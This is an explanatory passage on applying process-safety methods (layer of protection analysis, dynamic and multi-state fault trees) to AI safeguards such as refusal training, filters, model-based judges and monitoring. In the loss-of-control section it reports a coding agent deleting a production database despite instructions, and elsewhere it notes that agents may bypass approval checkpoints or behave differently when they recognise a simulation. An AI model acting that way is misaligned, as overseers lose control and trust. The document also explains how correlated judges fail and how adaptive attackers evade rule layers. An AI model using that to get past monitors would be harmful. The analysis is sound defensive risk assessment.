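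Suppose each of three steps succeeds with probability 0.1 if a new model is weak and 0.9 if it is strong, and the two cases are equally likely. To find the chance that all three steps succeed, the analyst has to calculate it for each case and then average the results, as with the pessimist and the strong optimist in the survival table. This gives (0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.365. Multiplying the steps' average chances of 0.5 gives only 0.125.

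Murray and colleagues partly avoid this error in their cyber-attack models by asking experts to estimate every step for a fixed level of AI capability, which separates the weak case from the strong one. But two models with the same benchmark score may still differ in how useful they are to a real attacker, and that difference could affect all the steps at once.

### Stating the assumption, and the case for leaving dependence out

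Published models of AI risk treat dependence in different ways. Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on all the earlier ones, as do Cappelen and colleagues. Murray and colleagues condition each step only on the previous one, and the 2026 bow-tie for loss of control draws every input independently. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and modellers can rarely justify this assumption.

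Modellers have a practical reason to leave out correlations between parameters. Jackson and colleagues note that 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45, and each pair could have its own correlation. If nobody knows those correlations, adding them may create more uncertainty than it removes. Pairwise correlations also don't fully describe how three or more failures depend on one another. A complete description for 10 yes/no events needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 probabilities, far more than any group of experts could estimate sensibly.

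This argument supports using simple models, but it only weakly supports assuming independence. Leaving out a correlation also estimates it, at 0, and this usually makes safeguards look better than they are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raised a similar objection about redundant software at NASA. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures when a system must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments aren't strong enough either.

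An analyst can instead use a single factor and show how much it matters. For the hosted model, keeping refusal and the filter at a failure probability of 0.1 each gives:

| Share of failures from the shared flaw (β) | Correlation between R and F | Both fail | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.053 | 11.5 |
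| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 21.0 |

The table is useful even if the company doesn't know the exact value of β. If it can tolerate 25 successes a year, dependence between these two safeguards can't push the total over the limit. If it can tolerate only 5, it needs evidence that β is not much above 0.1. For a larger system, the analyst could draw the shared cause as a separate node in a Bayesian network, with arrows to everything it affects.

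For safeguards that fail often, that evidence is fairly easy to collect. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own faults with how often it misses faults from an independent source. In the hosted-model example with β at 0.2, the filter misses 10 percent of harmful answers overall but 26.5 percent of those that get past refusal. A test with 100 answers of each kind would probably reveal the difference. Developers have begun to measure how independent their safety gates are in this way.

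The same test doesn't work for very reliable safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 attempts and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion attempts. A company that ran a million tests would probably see no joint failures, even if the joint failure rate were a thousand times higher than that.

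## Counting safeguards as independent layers of protection

A company that can't measure how often its safeguards fail together can still decide which ones to count when estimating risk. Chemical companies do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a short calculation in which a safeguard lowers the estimated risk only if it passes certain tests, including one for independence. According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, several companies had tried the method by 1997, and a book explaining it came out in 2001.

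### One cause and one consequence

Analysts apply LOPA to one cause and one consequence at a time, as AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* explains. They multiply the frequency of the cause by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the layer doesn't work when it is needed:

**frequency of consequence = frequency of cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ**

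Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank fails once in ten years. An operator should respond to a separate alarm, and *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives 0.1 as a typical probability of failure on demand (PFD) for that response. If an automatic valve with a PFD of 0.01 backs up the operator, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year. The analyst compares this figure with the limit the company has set. If the limit is 0.00001 overflows a year, the company needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1 or less.

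In the hosted-model example, the cause is a misuse attempt, which happens 1,000 times a year. Refusal training, the output filter and account monitoring have PFDs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 attempts succeed each year. Misuse by the attacker who holds an unprotected copy is a separate scenario with none of these layers, and it adds 1 success a year.

If the filter runs on the same language model that answers customers, the analyst does not count it as an independent layer, and 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 attempts succeed a year. If the company tolerates 5 a year by this route, three layers are enough, but with only two it needs another independent layer with a PFD of 0.25 or less.

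Striking out the filter means assuming that it misses every harmful answer that gets past refusal, which is a beta factor of 1. With a beta factor of 0.2, about 5 attempts would succeed. LOPA doesn't allow partial credit, so an analyst who wants a figure between 2 and 20 needs another method. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees where analysts can't ignore dependencies between layers.

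### Earning credit as a layer

A safeguard that earns credit is an independent protection layer. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, gives three minimum tests:

- **Effective:** the safeguard prevents the consequence when it works as designed.
- **Independent:** it works whatever caused the event and whichever other credited layers have failed.
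- **Auditable:** people can check periodically that it still works and achieves its PFD.

If one cause can disable two layers, the analyst credits only one of them. Primatech suggests choosing the layer with the higher PFD, to be conservative, or the one that has to act first. Choosing the higher PFD can be more cautious than necessary, because two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails.

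Analysts often misapply these tests. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, fuel companies sent LOPA studies to the British safety regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner examined 15 of them in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009). Many failed to show that their layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to share a level sensor or controller. Companies usually gave gauges and operators a PFD of 0.1, which they copied from a standard without supporting evidence.

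One company listed the failure of its tank gauge as a cause of overflow, then took credit for alarms that depended on the same gauge. It also multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, together cutting the estimate tenfold. The reviewers rejected both factors. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it lowered its risk estimate because it had a safety policy.

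### AI safeguards under the same tests

**Refusal training** is effective against a misuse attempt because the attacker gets no help when the model refuses. Developers can audit it with a set of harmful requests, but have to repeat the audit whenever they update the model. Whether it is independent depends on how the analyst words the cause. If the cause is "an attacker finds a jailbreak", refusal has already failed and the analyst should give it no credit. If the cause is a misaligned model that starts a harmful action itself, the training is part of that cause and so isn't independent of it.

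**An output filter** can count as a layer independent of the model's refusal if it works differently, such as by matching fixed patterns. It must also recognise harmful content in every form an attacker can read, including code words and other languages. A fixed list is easy to audit but rarely catches all of these forms. A filter built on a language model is more likely to catch them but less likely to be independent of refusal.

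**Model-based judges** are language models that read a proposed answer or action and return a verdict. A developer can add several cheaply, and each appears to add a layer of protection. But because language models share many errors, a cautious analyst would count all the judges as one layer. If the model that answers customers is similar to the judge, the analyst may have to count that model's refusals and the judge together as one layer.

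Human approvers don't share a model's weights, but their approval is still not independent if they see only the model's own summary of an action, or only the actions that a judge has flagged. In the second case, a harmful action that the judge passes never reaches them. Workload matters too. Chambers and colleagues advise care in crediting operators who must answer alarms while doing other jobs, and a programmer who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day is in a similar position.

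**Account checks** at sign-up use information that the model never handles, such as a passport or payment card, so disguising a request doesn't defeat them. They don't stop an attacker who uses his real name and has no record. Account monitoring is less independent because it reads what customers ask. If the hosted model's monitoring also ran on the same language model, the analyst would remove it from the calculation too, and 100 of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Monitoring must also stop the attacker before he gets what he wants. It is hard to audit from ordinary records because the company doesn't know about the attackers it missed.

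**Weight security**, meaning protection of the model's files against theft, fails the test of effectiveness for the hosted route but is the main layer for the unprotected copy. An attacker who uses the hosted service doesn't need the files. Failures of weight security can stay hidden. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares hidden failures to a flat spare tyre, which the driver may not notice until he needs it. A company can look for such failures by paying specialists to try to steal the files.

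### Testing whether gates fail independently

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an October 2026 preprint by Yang, tests the independence of gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. It uses 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate is a rule layer of 174 text patterns, and the other four are language-model judges.

| Pair of gates | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
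|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges jointly missed 29 of the 560 actions, almost five times as many as expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer and the judge jointly missed 7, close to the number expected under independence.

Yang converts these results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would miss equally often together. If P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates (for two gates, the square root of their product), then:

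**equivalent layers = ln P / ln g**

For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have. For the rule layer and the judge it is 2.1, slightly more than two because they missed fewer actions together than independence would predict.

If the hosted model's refusal and filter overlapped as much as these two judges, the probability that both fail would be 0.1 to the power 1.3, or about 0.05. Roughly 10 of 1,000 attempts would then succeed, halfway between the 2 and the 20 that LOPA gives.

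The measure needs a correction when the gates differ in accuracy. Suppose one gate misses half of all harmful actions and another misses 5 percent, all of which the first also misses. The first gate adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.6 layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result.

A gate can also refer an action to a human, and Yang reports every result twice, counting referrals once as catches and once as misses. The table above counts them as catches. When they count as misses, any two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, a rule layer with a judge is worth 1.9 to 2.1, and all four judges together are worth only 1.65. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4 percent with referrals counted as catches and 9.8 percent with them counted as misses. A LOPA analyst could credit those referrals only if a person was available to review them.

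Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang ran a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with each of the other four gave the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers, about the same as pairing two judges from a single company.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

A gate's own miss rate did not predict how many harmful actions it caught that the other gates missed. Yang took each possible group of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but an extra gate caught. Across the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22, with referrals counted as misses. Their own miss rates were similar, at 13.9 percent for the rule layer and an average of 13.3 percent for the judges.

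Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the new rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. The actions they did catch were easy for the judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of harmful actions, yet it still caught 9 that a group of judges had missed. A developer who chose gates by their individual scores would have added the cloud rules and rejected the list.

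An independent safeguard also needs a low miss rate to add much protection. The rule layer missed 53 percent of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud systems, which its standard rules didn't cover. An independent safeguard with that miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions that another safeguard misses, so in LOPA it would lower the estimated frequency of harm by a factor of only about two.

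The evidence for the rule layer's independence is also limited. Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but a formal test did not establish independence. Yang built the rule layer, and developers had tuned or patched it using two of the three collections. On a fourth collection, from another team, every gate missed most of the harmful actions. When a rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

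The study also doesn't establish why the judges overlap. Yang estimates that 32 to 62 percent of the overlap comes from some cases being harder than others, depending on how the analysis measures it. For LOPA, the cause matters less than the overlap, since the two judges shouldn't count as two full credits either way.

Auditing the judges was also difficult. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the log field naming the model revealed the substitution. Chemical engineers expect a formal review before anyone modifies a protection layer, but a company that rents a model as its judge may not learn that it has changed.

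### Credits that depend on the attacker

Basic LOPA gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, according to AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis*. An estimate this rough suits AI safeguards in one respect, because nobody knows whether a filter misses 8 or 12 percent of real attacks. The miss rate also depends on the attacker, which is a bigger problem than the imprecision.

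Suppose 900 of the hosted model's 1,000 attempts come from casual users and 100 from experts. Refusal and the filter each miss 2 percent of the casual attempts and 82 percent of the expert ones, so each still misses 10 percent overall. LOPA's rule of taking one cause at a time suggests a separate calculation for each group, with monitoring at 0.2 for both:

- Casual users: 900 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.07 successes a year
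- Experts: 100 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.2 = 13.4 successes a year

The total is about 13 instead of 2, even though the layers are independent within each group. Neither safeguard reduces experts' successes by a factor of ten. If experts made three times as many attempts, their successes would rise to about 40 with the same safeguards. A valve's PFD doesn't depend in this way on who works at the plant.

An attacker can also adapt to the safeguards, but no one did so in the gate study. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which would bring the rule layer's PFD close to 1. Yang also cites an earlier study, by Alotaibi and colleagues, in which an attacker adapted to a set of jailbreak defences. The failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs they could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Those defences all depended on one model,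 so we can't tell from this result how a separate rule layer would have held up.

Chemical plants face this problem too, now that hackers can reach their computers. A plant has a control system that runs the process and a safety system that shuts it down. Engineers keep the two physically separate, but a data link often connects them. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extends the formula to include an attacker who breaks into one system and crosses to the other.

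In an invented example, an attacker can break into each of two systems directly with probability 0.01 and cross the link between them in either direction with probability 0.3. The attacker then breaks into both with probability 0.006, compared with 0.0001 without the link. For the hosted model, an administrator's password that controls both the filter and account monitoring would be such a link. The extended formula still needs probabilities for the attacks, and Tantawy and colleagues note that agreed data exist for equipment failures but not for attacks.

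Direct proposals to use LOPA for safeguards on AI models appear rare. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* applies it to people and AI systems that run a chemical plant together, where the danger comes from the plant. The MIRI article borrows other ideas from refineries but doesn't mention LOPA. Yang tests only the multiplication on which LOPA depends.

A tolerable frequency is also missing. Many of the fuel-tank studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed used a target of one in a million a year for a person's risk of death. The MIRI article puts the highest risk that refineries routinely accept from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Its author knew of no major AI developer that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. The company in the hosted-model example would have to estimate how much harm a successful misuse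 attempt does before it could decide whether 2 or 20 a year is tolerable.

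## Failures that depend on order and timing

The hosted model's basic event M, "account monitoring acts too late", depends on a race between an attacker and the company's staff. The fault tree and the LOPA calculation both give it a fixed probability of 0.2, which stays the same if either side gets faster. To model the race, an analyst needs gates that ordinary fault trees lack.

### Why an AND gate can't mean "A before B"

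An AND gate passes a fault upward once both of its input faults have occurred, in either order. *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1992) gives an example where this is wrong because the order matters. A system has a main unit, a standby unit and a switch that brings in the standby. If the switch fails before the main unit, the standby can't take over and the system stops. If the main unit fails first, the standby is already running when the switch fails, so the system keeps working.

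An AI company would face the same problem with an output filter, a backup filter and a program that switches between them. Suppose the switch and the main filter each have a 0.1 probability of failing during a month, independently and with the same distribution of failure times. An AND gate gives a probability of 0.01 that both fail. But protection is lost this way only if the switch fails first, which happens in half of those cases, so the correct probability is 0.005.

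Analysts can write down the dangerous orders as cut sequences, which are cut sets with an order attached. Ruijters and Stoelinga do this for a similar system in their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*. The system fails if the switch fails and then the main unit, or if the main unit and the backup both fail in either order. It does not fail if only the main unit and then the switch fail. According to the survey, importance measures for cut sequences are not well developed, so ranking safeguards is harder than in an ordinary tree.

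### Four dynamic gates

Dugan and colleagues describe four gates for a dynamic fault tree, in which the result can depend on order.

A **priority-AND gate** passes the fault upward if A and B both occur and A comes first. It can model the failure of an AI agent that should ask a person before it does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent asks after acting, the person has only been notified and has no control. The analyst can put "agent acts" and "agent asks" under a priority-AND gate, in that order. An agent that acts and never asks needs a separate branch, because the gate requires both events. With this gate, making the second event happen sooner can lower the probability of failure. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that this often indicates a modelling error, but it makes sense here because an agent that asks sooner is less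 likely to have acted already.

A **spare gate** describes a unit with one or more replacements, and it fails only when the unit and all its replacements have failed. A cold spare can't fail while idle, a hot spare fails as readily as a unit in use, and a warm spare is in between. A backup filter may become less effective while idle, even though software doesn't wear out, because attackers keep finding new disguises. It therefore isn't truly a cold spare. Units can also share a spare. For example, an on-call team that covers two AI products can take over only for the one whose filter fails first.

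A **functional-dependency gate** has a trigger event that makes other events occur. If the output filter and account monitoring both rely on one language model, an outage of that model is the trigger, and it disables both. Dugan and colleagues use this gate to compare layouts of a computer with 16 processors, in four groups of three with one spare per group. The processors connect through four network elements, and when an element fails, the computer loses the processors connected to it. One layout puts all four spares on the same element. Another puts one spare on each element, where it can replace only a processor on that element. The second layout was at least five times as likely to fail during a ten-hour mission, mainly because losing two elements was enough to stop the computer. An AI company that runs each backup safeguard on the same servers as the safeguard it replaces has a similar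 weakness.

A trigger can also cause ties, as when an outage stops the filter and monitoring at the same instant. Dugan and colleagues' wording of the priority-AND gate requires A to occur before B, which excludes ties, whereas Ruijters and Stoelinga's formal definition includes them. An analyst who combines a trigger with a priority-AND gate has to check which rule the software uses.

A **sequence-enforcing gate** allows events to happen only in a given order, whereas a priority-AND gate allows any order and checks which one occurred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input. If such a checkpoint blocks an action until a person approves it, a mistaken approval must come before the harmful action. A sequence-enforcing gate can represent this rule, but the software that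 solves the tree then never generates a case in which the agent acts first. If the agent can bypass the checkpoint, the tree omits the most dangerous case.

*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) reports that in 2009 Khand adapted all of these gates except the spare gate for attack trees.

### Solving a dynamic tree

Dugan and colleagues solve a dynamic tree by converting it into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a rate for each move between them. The next move depends only on the current state. Each state records which components have failed and, where it matters, in what order. A program generates the chain from the tree the analyst draws.

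Ruijters and Stoelinga analyze a system with three components whose failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 per unit of time. The system fails once all three have failed, but only if the second component failed before the third. The Markov chain has 16 states: one in which everything works, three with one failure, six with two failures in a particular order, and six with all three. The system has failed in three of the last six. The probability of system failure after one unit of time is 0.22, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary AND gate, which ignores the order.

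The number of states grows very fast. Ten components have 1,024 combinations of working and failed parts, but 9,864,101 possible histories if the order of failures matters. Dugan and colleagues keep the chain manageable by stopping after a few failures and calculating a lower and an upper bound. For the better of the two computer layouts, stopping after two failures gave 123 states and an upper bound six times the lower one. Allowing a third failure made the bounds almost equal, but it required 961 states and increased the running time from 99 seconds to 44 minutes on a computer of the time. This shortcut relies on short missions in which more than a few failures are improbable, so it suits processors better than AI safeguards that each fail one time in ten.

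Splitting a dynamic tree into independent parts can make it much faster to solve. The method in *BDDs Strike Back* solves each independent dynamic part as a small Markov chain, replaces it with a single basic event, and solves the remaining ordinary tree with a binary decision diagram. On a test set of 124 dynamic trees, it solved nearly all within a second and was often several orders of magnitude faster than converting the whole tree. It helps little if most of the tree is one large dynamic part.

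The basic Markov method also assumes constant failure rates, which poorly describes an attacker who learns. Simulation avoids this assumption. A computer draws a time for every event, checks whether the top event follows, and repeats this many times. The simulation can use any distribution of failure times and include repairs. But if the top event has a probability of one in a million, a million runs will produce it only about once. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) develops simulation methods for such cases.

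### The hosted model as a race

For the hosted model, the analyst can replace M with two competing events, the attacker completing the harmful steps and the company's staff stopping him. The analyst should use a priority-OR gate, which *One Net Fits All* (2018) defines as failing only if its leftmost input occurs before any of the others. A priority-AND gate would be wrong because it would count the harm only once the staff had responded, too late.

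Suppose the harm takes 120 minutes on average and the response takes 30, which is about the monitoring delay that one AI developer has published. If both times follow an exponential distribution, each event is equally likely to happen in any minute, however long the race has already lasted. The probability that harm comes first then depends only on the two averages:

**P(harm first) = average response time / (average harm time + average response time)**

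This gives 30 / 150 = 0.2, the figure in the original tree. If AI makes the harmful steps ten times faster, the harm takes 12 minutes on average and the probability rises to 30 / 42 = 0.71, although monitoring works as before. With the unprotected copy included, about 8 of 1,000 misuse attempts succeed instead of 3. The company would have to cut its average response time to 3 minutes to bring the probability back to 0.2.

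The exponential distribution makes the arithmetic easy, but it implies that an attacker sometimes finishes a two-hour job almost at once. Other assumptions with the same averages give different results:

| Assumption | Harm takes 120 minutes | Harm takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both times exponential | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Harm in four equal exponential steps, response exponential | 0.06 | 0.68 |
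| Harm time fixed, response exponential | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Both times fixed | 0 | 1 |

In every row, faster harm greatly reduces the value of monitoring. Under the first three assumptions, the probability that harm comes first ranges from 0.02 to 0.20 before the attacker speeds up and, more narrowly, from 0.67 to 0.71 afterwards. If both times are fixed, the faster side always wins, so the probability rises from 0 to 1.

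The spread of response times matters as well. Suppose staff respond in 5 minutes nine times out of ten, but take 255 minutes the tenth time because nobody is on duty. The average is still 30 minutes. If the harm takes a fixed time, the probability that it occurs before staff respond is 0.1, whether that time is 12 minutes or 120. This company would gain more from a night shift than from faster alerts, but it couldn't learn this from its average response time.

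### Letting a simulator grow the tree

In an ordinary event tree, the analyst chooses the branch points and their probabilities in advance. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021), for example, gives reactor operators a probability between 0.02 and 0.2 of failing to shut off a coolant pump after its seals lose cooling. The probability doesn't change with how the accident has unfolded or how much time the operators have left.

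In a dynamic event tree, a simulator creates the branches as it calculates how temperatures, pressures and other conditions change over time. When a valve should open or the operators might act, the simulator copies its current state for each possible outcome, assigns each copy a probability and continues them all. The simulation then determines the order and timing of later events.

Nuclear engineers have used this method to study accidents such as the rupture of a steam generator tube, which slowly drains coolant from the reactor. The condition of the plant, and therefore what later safeguards must do, depends on whether operators find the leak after 10 minutes or after 40. *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) cites a study of this accident and a series of papers on ADS-IDAC, a program that simulates both the control-room crew and the plant. The drawback is again the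 number of branches, because three outcomes at each of ten points make 59,049 runs.

Simulating a crew requires data about real people. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, faced a tube rupture on a realistic simulator. The researchers recorded eye movements and simulator logs, then used the data to calibrate a model of how well operators understand the situation as it changes.

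A dynamic event tree for an AI agent would need a simulator of the agent, its environment and its overseers. Work from 2026 provides parts of this, but a complete tree does not appear to exist yet.

The agent is the easiest part in one respect, because a company can run the real one many times from the same starting point. *agent-risk* (2026) uses logs and selective reruns to decide whether to approve changes to an agent. In a command-line sandbox, the logs alone were not enough to decide on either of two proposed "retry gates". Rerunning only the undecided cases took half as many calls to the agent as a live test and led to the same decisions. But the method can restore only saved files, so it could not undo an agent's emails or payments. It also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it, and the demonstrations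 used only honest agents.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) presents a method that follows an agent's actions forward and calculates the highest probability that they break a rule, such as one against leaking sensitive files. This can reveal risks that checking each fact separately would miss. Suppose each of five messages has a 0.3 probability of naming a secret client. No single message would exceed a threshold of 0.5, but if the messages are independent, the probability that at least one names the client is 0.83. The method tracks what the agent does with data, but not whether a person could step in first.

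Overseers are probably the hardest part to simulate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how often they detect a problem, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental workload, and whether the system recovers. Few AI companies could match the nuclear industry's data on this. *NuHF Claw* (2026) limits what an AI assistant may do in a nuclear control room by combining a model of the operator's workload and confusion with a changing estimate of risk. If the operator seems overloaded, the assistant may only suggest actions, which the operator must approve. This keeps a person in control but gives them more to check when they are already overloaded. The risk estimate takes up to 150 seconds, which may be fast enough for a slow leak but not for an agent that acts every few seconds.

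### Defences and models that keep changing

Even a dynamic tree usually describes a single incident with fixed rules. Jackson and colleagues point out that defenders and attackers adapt to each other during an attack that may last weeks, and that both change their methods from month to month. Modellers could add variables for each period, or functions for how defenders respond, but every addition requires more estimates and adds uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues also suggest agent-based modelling, which simulates attackers and defenders as separate decision-makers, or keeping the models simple and revising them often. Participants in their workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

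In the hosted-model example, suppose new AI models halve the average time to harm every four months, from 120 minutes to 15 by the end of a year. If the average response time stays at 30 minutes, the probability that harm comes first rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.5 and then 0.67. A company that revises its tree once a year would use 0.2 the whole time. That figure would stay correct if the company also halved its response time every four months. However, a tree built for one incident doesn't include how fast either time is falling.

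The workshop's participants generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger a revision, as well as a fixed schedule. Such changes could include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a recorded assumption. The company could therefore record the assumption that "harm takes 120 minutes" with the evidence for it, and repeat the measurement before putting each new model into service.

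## Failures that come in degrees

The race between the attacker and the company's staff had only two possible endings: he finished or they stopped him. But if staff cut him off after 100 of his 120 minutes, he may still leave with most of what he wanted. Other safeguards can fail partly too. A model may refuse a dangerous request but still explain its hardest step, and a filter may delete half of an answer and let the rest through. To draw an ordinary fault tree, the analyst has to decide how much must get through before a safeguard counts as failed.

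Mistakes by AI systems also vary in severity. A language model that summarises a patient's record may leave out an old appointment or a drug allergy. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to such summaries. In FMECA, analysts list the ways something can fail and rank them by how much they matter, so the missing allergy would rank above the missing appointment. But FMECA has no gates, so it doesn't give the probability that several partial failures combine into a serious one.

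### Partial loss of control

People can also partly lose control of an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) compares two influential definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition includes this case, but the report's definition excludes it because people easily regained control.

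Stix and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a spectrum with two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage:

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily stop, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
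| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

The deleted database is a deviation, a category that Stix and colleagues don't count as loss of control. They argue that no concrete scenario in the literature is that small. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion. This is weak evidence about where loss of control begins, because scenario writers may prefer large disasters.

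The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of the assessment's several thresholds, which applied to cyberattacks on data. The threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore cause only a deviation on their scale, although a cyberattack that did the same damage would count as a national-level event in the 2011 assessment.

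Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar estimate for both dimensions of their graph, which they consider close enough for the 12 scenarios. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the graph can't show a severe event that people stop within an hour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, which is hard to reconcile with the original description, "difficult to contain". An AI that keeps copying itself onto new computers but does little damage fits none of the three degrees well.

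Stix and colleagues say that the boundaries between their degrees are not exact and that an event can grow from one degree into another. They also warn that control can slip away so gradually that nobody can tell when it was lost. This is especially likely in what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* calls passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems because they face competition or trust the systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an accumulative form, in which vulnerabilities build up until a trigger causes the loss of control. An ordinary fault tree can show the trigger but not the build-up.

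### Several levels in one tree

A multi-state fault tree gives each component more than two levels. Its structure function φ is a rule that turns the levels of all the components into a level for the top event:

**φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = 0, 1, … or M**

In an ordinary tree, every x and the result are either 0 or 1. If 0 means no failure and higher numbers mean worse failures, the AND gate outputs the lowest level among its inputs and the OR gate outputs the highest. Some authors number the levels the other way. In *AFDI* (2015), a paper on diagnosing computer faults, 0 is complete failure and the highest number is perfect working order.

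Suppose the hosted model and its output filter each leak nothing with probability 0.90, part of an answer with probability 0.08 and all of it with probability 0.02. Each safeguard still fails to some degree 10 percent of the time. The user receives the lesser of the two leaks, so if the model gives a complete answer and the filter passes only part of it, the user gets that part.

Analysts can solve such a tree with a multi-valued decision diagram, an extension of the binary decision diagram. Each node stands for one component and has an outgoing branch for every level, and each route ends at a level of the top event:

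```
Model's leak
├── nothing (0.90) ......................... NOTHING     0.9000
├── something (0.08)
│   └── Filter's leak
│       ├── nothing (0.90) ................. NOTHING     0.0720
│       └── something or everything (0.10) . SOMETHING   0.0080
└── everything (0.02)
    └── Filter's leak
        ├── nothing (0.90) ................. NOTHING     0.0180
        ├── something (0.08) ............... SOMETHING   0.0016
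        └── everything (0.02) .............. EVERYTHING  0.0004
```

The user gets a partial answer with probability 0.0080 + 0.0016 = 0.0096 and a complete one with probability 0.0004. A binary tree gives a failure probability of 0.01 if it counts either kind of answer as a failure and 0.0004 if it counts only complete answers, a 25-fold difference.

*Using Decision Diagrams to Compactly Represent the State Space* (2020) explains that several branches of a stored diagram can lead into the same node. Ten safeguards with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but under the lesser-leak rule the diagram needs only 19 nodes and three endings, because only the smallest leak so far matters at each point.

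The cut-off also affects what the company should fix. With account monitoring and the unprotected copy back in the tree, about 3 in 1,000 attempts yield at least a partial answer, and the copy accounts for a third of them. Only about 1.1 in 1,000 yield a complete answer, and the copy accounts for 93 percent of those. A company that worries about partial answers should improve safeguards on the hosted model, while one that worries only about complete answers should protect its files. Among leaks that get past both the model and the filter, complete answers do more total harm than partial ones only if each is more than 24 times as harmful.

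Partial answers matter more if an attacker can combine them. Suppose any two partial answers make a complete one, and monitoring doesn't stop the attacker from making 100 independent requests. The probability that he gets a complete answer is then 0.28. An analyst who ignored partial answers would calculate 0.04.

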